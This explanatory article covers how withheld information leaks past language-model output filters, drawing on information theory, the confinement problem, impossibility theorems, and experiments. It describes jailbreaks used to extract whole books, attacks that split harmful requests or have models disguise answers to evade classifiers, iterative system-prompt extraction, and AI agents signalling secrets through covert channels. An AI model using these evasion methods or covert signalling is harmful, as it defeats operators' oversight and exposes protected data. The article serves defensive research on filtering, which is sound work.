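# Information leakage in output filtering: why withheld information escapes from language model outputs

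## What it means to withhold information

Output filtering is the practice of checking what a language model has written before the user receives it, and blocking or changing whatever the operator wants to withhold. The information to be withheld, called the secret, may be a customer's record, a password, a passage of copied text or the method for making a nerve agent. Information leakage is the escape of the secret despite these precautions. A filter can remove every sentence that states a fact and still let through enough for a patient user to work the fact out. An observer is anyone who sees some of the system's behaviour and tries to learn the secret from it.

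### How a model writes, and where an operator can step in

A language model is a program that continues text. Its context is everything it receives before it answers, usually the operator's instructions (the system prompt, which the user normally does not see), any documents, and the conversation so far. From the context, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation until the reply is complete.

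Claude Shannon's 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* described a source of text that chooses symbols one after another, with probabilities that depend on the symbols already chosen. Shannon generated his sample texts by looking back a letter or two, whereas a current language model's probabilities can depend on the whole context. If a customer's bank balance is in the context, it is an input to the calculation of every token in the reply. The balance may not affect the reply, but nothing in the procedure prevents it from doing so.

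Operators and developers can withhold information in four ways. The easiest is to add an instruction to the system prompt, such as a line telling the model never to disclose the account number. How well this works depends on how well the model follows instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which models should follow applicable instructions from the company, developers and users, which can include an operator's confidentiality rule. The second way is refusal training, in which the developer adjusts the model itself on many examples until it declines certain kinds of request. The other two are filters outside the model. An input filter checks the user's message before the model answers it, and an output filter inspects the model's answer and passes, changes or blocks it.

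*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a filter. The provider fixes a set of permissible texts. The filter returns a text unchanged if it belongs to the set, and otherwise replaces it with one that does, such as a statement that the system can't answer. The provider can use a syntactic or a semantic filter, both of which classify pieces of text. A syntactic filter checks for given strings or patterns, such as slurs on a list. A semantic filter checks what a text means or could be used for, such as whether it explains how to commit a crime.

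Large deployments combine these measures. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, describes how Anthropic guards its Claude models with one classifier on the input and another on the output. The output classifier scores the reply token by token as it streams to the user, and halts generation when the score crosses a threshold. Anthropic began using both classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors, and have made progress against attempts to bypass them, but attackers still succeed at a high rate.

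### Three kinds of secret

Secrets reach a model by different routes, and the route affects which of these measures has a chance of working.

Some secrets are in the model's context. For example, a support assistant that answers questions about an order may have the customer's whole record there, including their address and payment history. The operator put the record there and could remove it, but the assistant would then be less useful. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, point out that personal assistants need calendars, credentials and health records to do their work, and also routinely write emails and messages to third parties.

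Other secrets are in the training data. Suppose a programmer published a private key by mistake, a long string that proves the right to log in to a server, and a model's developer later collected that page along with billions of others. The model may be able to reproduce the key. Unlike with the customer's record, nobody may know the key is there, and a filter cannot compare outputs with a string that nobody has listed.

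The last kind is knowledge the model has but should not pass on, such as a technique for making a pathogen more dangerous. A model can express this knowledge in countless wordings, or in fragments, so no single string embodies it. Much of it is also ordinary science that students and doctors have good reason to ask about. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, represent such knowledge as a set of questions and the answers that would give a malicious asker the dangerous knowledge. They then ask how much closer the asker is to those answers after talking to the model.

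### What counts as a leak

Checking whether a language model's reply states or implies a secret is an incomplete test for leaks, according to Fairoze and colleagues, because the reply's length, formatting, style and choice of tokens can all vary with a secret it never mentions. Much of the testing of language models still rests on the everyday view that a secret is safe as long as nobody says it. In the standard privacy benchmarks, as Fairoze and colleagues describe them, a judge looks for the secret in the model's output word for word, in paraphrase or by direct implication, and records that nothing leaked if it finds none of these.

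Under a stricter definition, a leak is any change the system's behavior causes in what an observer should believe about the secret. The idea comes from cryptography. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, Shannon treated an enemy's knowledge as a set of propositions with probabilities attached. The enemy assigns a probability to each possible meaning of a coded message before intercepting it, and recalculates afterwards. Shannon called secrecy perfect when these probabilities stay the same whatever the enemy intercepts.

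A support assistant that holds a customer's two-digit security code might reply, "Your request is being processed." If it would have sent that sentence whatever the code was, an observer learns nothing about the code. But if, through some quirk, it sends that sentence only when the code is below 50 and otherwise writes "We are processing your request," the same harmless sentence rules out half of the possible codes. Inspecting the sentence can't distinguish the two cases, because they differ in what the assistant would have written for other codes. Shannon made a similar point about ciphers, that the keys the sender might have used matter to the enemy as much as the one actually used.

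This argument assumes that the observer knows how the system behaves with other secrets. Shannon made the same assumption about ciphers and defended it as pessimistic, therefore safe, and in the long run realistic. The assumption is hardly pessimistic for a public language model, because anyone with an account can write a system prompt, insert invented codes and record how the replies differ.

The definition counts trivial changes of belief as well as useful ones. For example, a login page must show whether a password was right, so a stranger who enters a guess learns something about the password. One could fairly object that this is too broad, but the objection bears on which leaks an operator should tolerate, and deciding that requires knowing how large they are.

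### Measuring leaks in bits

Shannon's 1948 paper measures information by the logarithm of the number of possibilities. When the logarithm is base 2, the unit is the bit. An observer gains one bit when the number of equally likely possibilities halves. A decimal digit has ten possible values, so it carries log₂(10), or about 3.32 bits.

A two-digit code has 100 possible values, from 00 to 99. If all are equally likely, learning the code in full yields log₂(100) = 6.64 bits. Smaller discoveries yield less:

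| What the observer learns | Codes still possible | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| The code is even | 50 | 1 bit |
| The first digit is 4 | 10 | 3.32 bits |
| The code is not 47 | 99 | 0.0145 bits |
| The code is 47 | 1 | 6.64 bits |

A single exclusion, as in the third row, reveals a negligible amount of information, but exclusions add up. An observer who rules out fifty of the hundred codes one at a time has gained exactly one bit, and one who rules out ninety-nine knows the code.

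Entropy extends the measure to cases where the possibilities are not equally likely. It is the average information an observer would gain from learning the value. To calculate it, take log₂(1/p) for each possible value, where p is its probability, and average the results, weighting each by p. With 100 equally likely codes, the entropy is 6.64 bits. The answer to "Is the code 47?" has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, because a "yes" would provide 6.64 bits but has a 1% chance, while a "no" would provide 0.0145 bits.

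Measuring a leak by the fall in the observer's entropy can give the wrong answer, because an observer who starts with a false belief may learn something and become less certain. *Belief in Information Flow*, by Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, gives an example. A password is A, B or C. Because of a tip, an attacker gives A a probability of 0.98, and B and C 0.01 each. The attacker tries A and the system rejects it, because the password is C. The attacker now thinks B and C equally likely. The attacker's entropy has risen from about 0.16 bits to 1 bit, so the entropy measure gives a negative leak, even though the attacker has learned that the password is not A. Clarkson and colleagues therefore measure accuracy, meaning how close the attacker's beliefs are to the truth. The probability given to the correct password rose from 0.01 to 0.5, a fiftyfold increase, which amounts to a leak of 5.64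 bits.

Measuring a leak by the bits an attacker gains can mislead when the aim is to judge danger. An attacker whose probability for the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9 gains 3.17 bits, and so does one whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.009, although the second still knows almost nothing. Glukhov and colleagues (2024) multiply the gain by the final probability, which gives 2.85 for the first attacker and 0.03 for the second. Whether to use this weighting depends on the operator's concerns, and an operator worried about small leaks accumulating might prefer the unweighted figure. Both measures are zero if the attacker's beliefs have not changed.

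### The confinement problem

Computer scientists faced a practical version of this problem long before language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on a shared computer and has to give it confidential data for it to do its job. Ordinary access controls can keep the program away from the customer's other files, but they don't control what it does with the data it is allowed to use, including whether it passes that data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. Such leaks are harder for the customer to notice than wrong results because they generally leave no sign.

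Lampson listed several ways a program could leak data to its owner. It could save the data in a file for the owner to collect, or send the owner a message. It could encode the data in the bill, since the owner must receive a copy; a strict format for bills would reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but not to zero. It could open and close a file in a pattern, which another program could read by testing whether the file was in use. Or it could vary how hard it worked the machine, so that a second program running alongside could detect the slowdowns. That last signal is noisy, but Lampson observed that a suitable code gets the data through reliably however slight the effect.

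Lampson sorted the routes by which information leaks into storage, such as files; legitimate channels, such as the bill for a service; and covert channels, such as system load, which nobody intended to carry information. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, add power consumption to the examples and single out timing channels, which carry information in when something happens. For language models, it helps to define a channel broadly as any observable feature of a system that varies with the secret, whether or not anyone designed it to carry information.

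Isolating the program completely would solve the problem, but Lampson thought that impractical. His note instead proposes masking, in which the customer, not the program, determines everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. A purchase order does this for the bill. Masking the load on the machine might mean slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity. Computer scientists later gave the name noninterference to the general goal that what an observer sees should be the same whatever the secret is. Where masking is too inefficient, Lampson suggested limiting how many bits the covert channels can carry. Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that a system can close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert one seems to impose an unreasonable penalty on performance, according to a summary of his paper in lecture slides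 from Purdue University.

A filtered language model closely resembles Lampson's case. The operator corresponds to the customer, the model to the borrowed program, and the user, who receives the output, to the program's owner, who received the bill. But a free-text reply can carry far more information than a bill. If replies can be any length from 1 to 128 words, the length alone could carry up to 7 bits, more than enough for a two-digit code. On the other hand, Lampson had to consider a program deliberately written to leak, using a code agreed in advance. A language model can let a secret affect its replies without being designed to leak it, and the observer then has to find out by experiment how the replies vary.

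AI agents can still signal to each other deliberately, and the number of bits leaked can then be a poor measure of the harm. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that two capable agents with enough shared background could use a very small channel to send the one fact that does the most harm, such as whether a person has a particular diagnosis, which takes only one bit. When the harm is spread over a long record, limiting the number of bits still protects most of the record.

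Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel through which information could leak from a system of even moderate complexity. An output filter checks only one channel, the text of the reply, and only for what its designers thought to forbid. The secret can still leak through any observable feature of the model that depends on it and that the filter doesn't check.

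## Whether a filter can recognise what it must block

An output filter reads only the text of the reply, and even there it has to separate forbidden text from permitted text. How hard that is depends on the kind of filter. A syntactic filter matches strings or patterns, so the operator can state exactly what it blocks, and a short program can do the checking. A semantic filter judges meaning, and is usually another language model trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable text. It can catch wordings that nobody listed, but nobody can state in advance exactly which texts it will block.

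### Exact copies and near copies

Exact matching works well when the secret is short, fixed and known to the operator. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets, including a login token, into the system prompt of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A separate copy of the model attacked it, sending ten prompts a round for up to 500 rounds and revising them based on the replies. A screen on the user's messages failed at round 39, and security rules in the system prompt failed at round 49. The longest-lasting defense that relied on a model's judgment failed at round 277. A filter that blocked any reply containing a piece of the system prompt let nothing through in 15,000 attacks.

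The finding of zero leaks needs to be read with care because the researchers detected leaks by searching the replies for the secret strings and for runs of seven or more words from the system prompt, which is almost the same search that the filter performed. A reply that got past the filter could hardly register as a leak, and one that conveyed the token in an altered form would have escaped both checks. Most of the researchers also work for Swept AI, whose testing tools the paper recommends. The experiment does establish that persuasion doesn't change the result of a string comparison, whereas it eventually worked on every defense that depended on a model's judgment.

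A long text can be altered in far more ways than a token can. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* with a filter that catches every sequence it is set to block. The filter was meant to stop a model from reproducing its training data word for word. Before the software adds a token to the reply, the filter checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence on a list drawn from the training data. If it would, the filter sets the token's probability to zero and the software draws a different one. The list is stored in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses an entry but occasionally flags a sequence that isn't there. In the experiments, the list held only sequences that occurred at least ten times, because models are most likely to memorize repeated text.

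The researchers tested the filter on GPT-Neo, a family of open models, using passages known to be in the training data. The replies became less like the originals, but some were still obvious copies with a misspelling, different punctuation, or "&" in place of "and". The filtered replies stayed near 0.6 on BLEU, a common measure that scores the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1, regardless of the model's size. This is largely because removing one token leaves the rest of the memorized passage in the context, so the original's next tokens are still the most likely, and the output passes the filter if about one token in ten differs.

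GitHub's Copilot, an assistant that writes code, had a comparable filter at the time, which blocked suggestions that overlapped with public code for about 150 characters. Copilot withheld a famous routine from the video game *Quake* when the researchers prompted for it plainly, but produced it after superficial changes to the style of the prompt. Ordinary prompts also sometimes led to near copies with slightly different spacing or capital letters.

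A looser filter would catch more of these, at a price. When Ippolito and colleagues counted as memorized any continuation that scored above 0.75 on BLEU, the amount of memorization they found in unfiltered models rose by up to a factor of two. They warn that this threshold errs in both directions. The more loosely a filter matches, the more often it blocks stock phrases and common knowledge, and people disagree about where copying ends. (A memorization filter's blocks can also disclose what the training data contains, which is a separate leak.)

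### Whole books from commercial models

Three years later, commercial systems still released long copied passages. For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four models in August and September 2025 with their usual refusal training and filters in place. They supplied the first sentence or so of a book, asked the model to continue, and kept asking for more if the reply roughly matched the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied directly. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt intended to get round a model's safeguards.

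Their measure, near-verbatim recall, is the share of a book's words that come out in long, closely matching passages in the right order. A program finds the stretches that the book and the output share word for word, joins neighbors separated by no more than two words, and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins what remains across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100. The matched words that survive, divided by the length of the book, give the recall. Words in the gaps don't count, and passages in the wrong order usually don't either, so the figure tends to understate the copying. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

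| Model | Jailbreak used | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Each row describes a single run. The researchers chose settings separately for each model, and they caution against reading the results as a ranking. The book is also an extreme case. The researchers tried 13 books, mostly ones that an earlier study found an open model had memorized heavily, yet most experiments gave a recall of 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced four books almost entirely, two of them out of copyright. A low percentage can still be a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4% came to about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter, after which it refused to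 continue. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published after the models' training data ended, and none of the four models got past the first step.

Most of these passages were so close to the originals that an exact-match filter containing the book's text ought to have caught them. The researchers couldn't see the providers' filters, so they couldn't tell whether the filters failed to detect the text or weren't checking for it. Google's system sometimes returned an empty reply with a link to its documentation on reciting copyrighted material, but the researchers found settings under which the text resumed. The experiment is therefore evidence about whole systems in 2025, and weaker evidence about what matching could achieve. The procedure still worked on some of the systems when Ahmed and colleagues' disclosure period ended in December 2025.

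### Programs, and Rice's theorem

A semantic filter is meant to catch forbidden content however it is worded. There are several mathematical arguments that no such filter can be fully reliable, but each depends on premises that a real system may or may not meet.

Language models write code, and an operator may want to block code that does damage. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to this problem. The theorem covers any property that concerns what a program does rather than how it is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has such a property.

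Suppose a perfect malware filter existed, and someone gave it a program that runs a calculation and erases the disk if the calculation ever ends. The filter's verdict would show whether the calculation ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every calculation, so a perfect filter can't exist.

The theorem assumes that programs can use unlimited memory, and that the filter must handle every possible program with no false positives or false negatives. Real computers have finite memory and models write programs of limited length, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, as Glukhov and colleagues concede. An operator can also avoid this limit by accepting false positives and blocking every program that the filter cannot show to be harmless. This would be safe, but it would block a great many useful programs. Glukhov and colleagues point to malware detection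 as a sign that the difficulty persists in practice, though the use of antivirus software is equally a sign that people find imperfect filters worth having.

### Texts that the reader can decode

Glukhov and colleagues offer a second theorem that does apply to texts of limited length. It has three premises:

1. If a text is forbidden, so is any reversible rewriting of it, provided the reader knows how to reverse it. A French translation of a forbidden recipe is as forbidden as the original when the reader knows French.
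2. The model can apply any rewriting that the user describes.
3. The user may know how to undo any rewriting whatever, and the filter has no means of finding out which.

These premises imply that the operator must permit every text or none. For example, a model might have only four possible replies, A, B, C and D, of which the operator forbids only D. One reversible rewriting swaps A with D and leaves B and C unchanged. By the second premise, the model may have composed D and written A in its place. By the third, the user may know about the swap. A would then convey D, so the first premise forbids A too. Swapping B or C with D rules them out in the same way, so the operator must either block all four replies or permit D. The general proof likewise matches a set of permitted texts one to one with a set of forbidden texts.

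As in the example of the two-digit security code, the words of a reply don't by themselves determine what it reveals, so a filter that examines only the words lacks information it needs to recognise what it must block.

The third premise is by far the weakest. It requires a filter to block a text because some reader might hold a key to it, even if no reader does. Some of these imagined keys already contain the secret. If a reader's codebook lists a complete recipe as the meaning of "Good morning", the reader has the recipe before the model replies and learns from the reply only which entry applies. For a rewritten text to give the reader new information, the model and the reader both need a rule that works on texts the reader hasn't seen. Users usually give the model such a rule in the conversation, where a filter that reads the conversation might find it. Glukhov and colleagues answer that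 the conversation may contain a program whose effect can be discovered only by running it. This argument again depends on Rice's theorem, which assumes unlimited memory and a filter that must never be wrong.

Whether models satisfy the second premise is an empirical question. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that language models often make mistakes when they carry out exact operations, but argued that a model with access to a code interpreter would not. A later measurement suggests that attackers get less accurate answers when they have the model disguise them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an Anthropic paper, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that scattered the question through a longer text and had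 the model disguise its answer. The researchers took the gap between the two attacks as a sign that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

The theorem doesn't apply to syntactic rules, because they need not treat a text and its rewritings alike. In the extreme case, an operator can limit the model to a list of approved replies. Glukhov and colleagues discuss this option and note how much less useful it makes the model. Approved replies can still reveal more together than they do individually.

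### Instructions locked behind a computation

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, base their argument on computing power, using time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. Such a puzzle is quick to make, but solving it takes a fixed and much larger amount of computation, which extra machines working in parallel can't speed up by much.

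In the original design, the maker multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and chooses a number r. The solution is the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n. A solver who has only n and r must square r, take the remainder, and repeat this on each result until they have squared t times. Each step needs the previous result, so the steps must be done in order. The maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, if p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver squares ten times to get 16. The maker divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 20, keeps the remainder 4, and calculates 2^4 = 16. Nobody has proved that solvers lack a shortcut, though decades of cryptographic practice support the assumption.

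Ball and colleagues' Theorem 1 applies to filters on the user's prompt and assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Under that assumption, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a language model and a source of malicious prompts that can make the model produce harmful output, and no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish the malicious prompts from the innocent ones. In the proof, the malicious source encrypts a request, locks the key in a puzzle, and uses the resulting string of apparently random bits to choose the words of an innocent-looking prompt. The model then recovers the bits, solves the puzzle and carries out the request, which takes more time than the filter has.

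The paper's Theorem 4 is about output filters. For every language model, there is a second model, about as fast, whose outputs are harmful by some measure. If time-lock puzzles exist, no efficient filter can distinguish these outputs from the first model's, even though the filter receives the prompt as well as the answer and may use more computing power than the model. "Efficient" here means polynomial time: the filter's running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of its task. Theorems 2 and 3 cover cases in which the model and the malicious user cooperate by using cryptographic keys.

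| Result | What the filter reads | Computing power the filter may have | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | Prompt | Much less than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Theorem 2 | Prompt | Any polynomial amount | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse); user and model share a secret key |
| Theorem 3 | Prompt | Any polynomial amount | Public-key encryption exists; the model has a published key |
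| Theorem 4 | Prompt and answer | Any polynomial amount, even more than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist; the measure of harm can reflect far longer computations |

Theorem 1 states that a vulnerable model exists, not that any model in use is vulnerable. The model in the proof has a special routine for extracting and solving hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues call its behavior contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until somebody exploited them. They cite the 2016 attack on programs running on the Ethereum blockchain, in which thieves took more than $60 million. Their argument is a good reason not to treat a filter as a guarantee for every possible model, but it isn't evidence about how any given model behaves.

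The gap in computing power that Theorem 1 requires is realistic, because operators don't want to pay for a filter as expensive as the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues note in the later conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), that the guard models in common use are far smaller than the systems they protect. They also tested two small open guard models, which both missed a large share of known jailbreak prompts and generally missed more when a prompt took some work to decode. The experiment supports the idea that the gap matters, but it provides little evidence about larger or better filters.

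An operator could close the gap by making the filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the operator could then just use the filter instead of the model, and would still have to make the filter trustworthy. This objection overlooks that the filter and the model can do different jobs. The filter can be a copy of the model specially trained to approve or block replies, and at least one developer has built such a system.

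Theorem 4 withstands both the objection about computing power and the reply that a filter may read the conversation. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which restates the result, points out that the measure of harm takes only the answer as its input, while the filter receives the prompt too, so the filter fails despite having more information. The theorem's weak point is its measure of harm. In the proof, finding the harm in an output takes a computation exponentially longer than the model's own, and only the measure can reflect it. Ball and colleagues think of the measure as the world itself, which eventually shows whether an answer did damage. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from certain kinds of client.

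Theorem 4 has limited implications for secrecy because neither the filter nor a reader with ordinary computers and no inside knowledge could extract the hidden message in its proof. A password or a recipe, by contrast, does harm when somebody reads it. Ball and colleagues say that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognize. Most withheld information falls between these extremes, and the theorem doesn't show where filtering becomes difficult.

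### How often deployed classifiers fail

None of the theorems shows how often forbidden text gets past a filter. A proof that some can is compatible with one success in ten attempts or one in ten billion. The best public figures come from Anthropic, whose classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation of these classifiers. The developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It might permit explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then generates many examples of both kinds, along with translations, paraphrases and disguised versions. The developers use these examples to train one classifier for prompts and another for outputs.

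Anthropic then invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a field. The attackers tried to get answers to ten weapons-related questions and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on them. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives, and none contained more than five answers at full detail. The prototype did give some harmful information, but many answers scored highly because they were long, so the scores may overstate how useful they were.

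The prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Its classifiers were specialized versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it lacked the gap in computing power that Theorem 1 assumes. Sharma and colleagues then built a version with smaller classifiers, aimed at chemical weapons. In automated tests using kinds of attack absent from the training data, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to under 5%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so it most affected people with legitimate reasons to ask them.

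These results are strong, but the best of them come from two different systems. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attack but refused nearly half of all requests. The practical version refused few requests, but it was tested with automated attacks that did not adapt to its weaknesses. In a later summary of the first generation, Anthropic also mentioned one universal jailbreak, found in a bug bounty program.

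Further attacks exposed two weaknesses that could be expected from the rewriting argument. Cunningham and colleagues report that people got past the classifiers by breaking harmful material into harmless-looking parts, or by having the model disguise its answers so that they made sense only alongside the conversation. The developers responded with a classifier that reads the prompt and the reply together. To reduce the computation this required, they first had a classifier that needs little computation screen everything and pass suspicious exchanges to a better one. They then replaced the lighter classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing each token. The model has to compute those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

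| System | Running cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

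Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets more than five of eight target questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. None of them found a method that answered all eight questions at that level. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. A refusal rate of 0.05% means one refusal in 2,000 exchanges, so most users would never see one.

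Using the probe fits what Ball and colleagues recommend. Their theorems apply to filters outside the model, and they conclude that safety requires access to its internals. If a model decodes a hidden request, the decoded request influences its activations, where a probe might detect it. Nobody has proved that a probe would detect it, but the theorems do not apply to this type of filter.

The improvement over the earlier design is less certain than it looks in the table. At the earlier rate of discovery, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average. If attempts were independent, they would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the later tests had different questions and payments. Participants in the bounty program found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without the probe either, but experts outside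 the program found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The rate per attempt depends on the attackers as well as the filter, and a determined specialist may do much better than the average participant.

A filter's failure rate also matters more for some secrets than for others. Making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without expertise needs good answers about nearly all of them. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. A filter that fails on more than half of single questions would therefore still stop most such projects, though an attacker who can retry each step would succeed more often than this calculation implies. The same filter would protect a customer's password poorly, because an attacker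 needs to get it only once.

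## Secrets that shape unrelated writing

Even when a model obeys an instruction never to mention a secret, the secret can still influence what it writes about something else. The influence may show in a story's setting or an essay's topic. A filter that judges the text would pass a story set in a music shop, because the story is harmless in itself. Researchers first measured this effect with words that nobody had asked a model to keep secret.

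### Irrelevant words that color a reply

In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) used the term semantic leakage for an undue influence of a prompt's words on the meaning of the reply, which makes the two more closely related than in ordinary text. OpenAI's GPT-4o continued "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver." For a man who likes koalas, it gave eucalyptus leaves as his favorite food. Even an idiom's unintended literal meaning can have this effect. When a prompt described a woman who got cold feet before speaking and hurt herself the next day, GPT-4o wrote that she injured an ankle.

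Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 such prompts and paired each with a control prompt that left out the irrelevant word, such as "His favorite food is" with no mention of koalas. A program judged which reply was closer in meaning to that word. If the word had no effect, the reply to the prompt containing it would be closer in 50% of pairs. All 13 models scored higher, between 61% and 86% depending on the model and the method of judging similarity. Two people who didn't know the purpose of the study scored one Llama model at 66.7%, compared with 71% to 77% from the automatic methods, so the automatic figures may be somewhat high.

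A word can influence text about somebody else simply by being in the context. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested whether the leakage comes only from a model keeping its description of one person consistent. It divided the prompt between two people, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still scored well above 50%, and four scored higher than when the prompt concerned only one person. These prompts were only two sentences long, and a single word may matter less in a context of many pages.

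Very small models show less of the effect because they fail to use the context. Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, compared four Qwen2.5 models and found that the smallest generally leaked least. It often wrote the same continuation whatever came before. Whether a house was black, green, brown or orange, the model wrote that the woman in the next sentence saw a tree in the yard.

### The secret-word experiment

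Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, asked whether an instruction to keep a word secret would stop it from influencing a story. They chose 15 words, including objects (violin, cactus), abstractions (patience, entropy) and plain terms such as "invoice" and "Tuesday". They put a word in the system prompt of a model, the writer, and asked it for a short story, which averaged about 450 words. The system prompt took one of five forms:

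- It gave the word without asking for secrecy.
- It gave the word and told the writer not to mention it or hint at it.
- It gave no word, as a control.
- It told the writer to avoid every theme, image or phrase associated with the word.
- It told the writer to keep the word secret and focus on a second word, a decoy.

Another copy of the same model, the guesser, then read the stories. In the two-story test, it read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one that matched a given word, so chance was 50%. Some guessers tended to pick the first story, so Holtzman and West presented every pair in both orders. In a harder test, the guesser read one story and had up to 20 attempts to guess the secret word.

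| Writer | Two-story test, told not to reveal | Two-story test, told to avoid all associations | Exact word named, told not to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 of 30 |
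| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 of 30 |

No story in any condition contained the secret word, so a filter that searched for it would have passed them all. When the word was "violin", Sonnet described a "stringed instrument, slender and elegant", and the guesser named the word on its first attempt. When it was "cactus", Opus wrote about a heroine who visits a greenhouse of succulents and desert flowers, and the guesser needed nine attempts.

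The guesser also named "lighthouse" at once, after Opus wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. This example is weaker than it looks because models often write about lighthouses anyway. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models that had not been given a secret, and 51.2% contained a lighthouse. Suppose a model always writes about a lighthouse when that is its secret, and half the time when it isn't. With 15 equally likely secrets, a lighthouse story raises the probability of "lighthouse" only from 6.7% to 12.5%. The two-story results are less vulnerable to this problem because they cover all 15 words.

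These results rest on few stories. Fifteen words make 105 pairs, and each pair provides four trials (two orders, with either word as the target). That gives the 420 trials behind most of the percentages, which implies a single story per word. The significance tests treat the trials as independent, but one odd story affects 14 pairs. GPT-5.4 was right every time for "entropy" and wrong every time for "bracket". A score near 50%, such as GPT-5.4's 42% or Gemini's 45%, could therefore come from a few stories that happened to resemble the wrong words.

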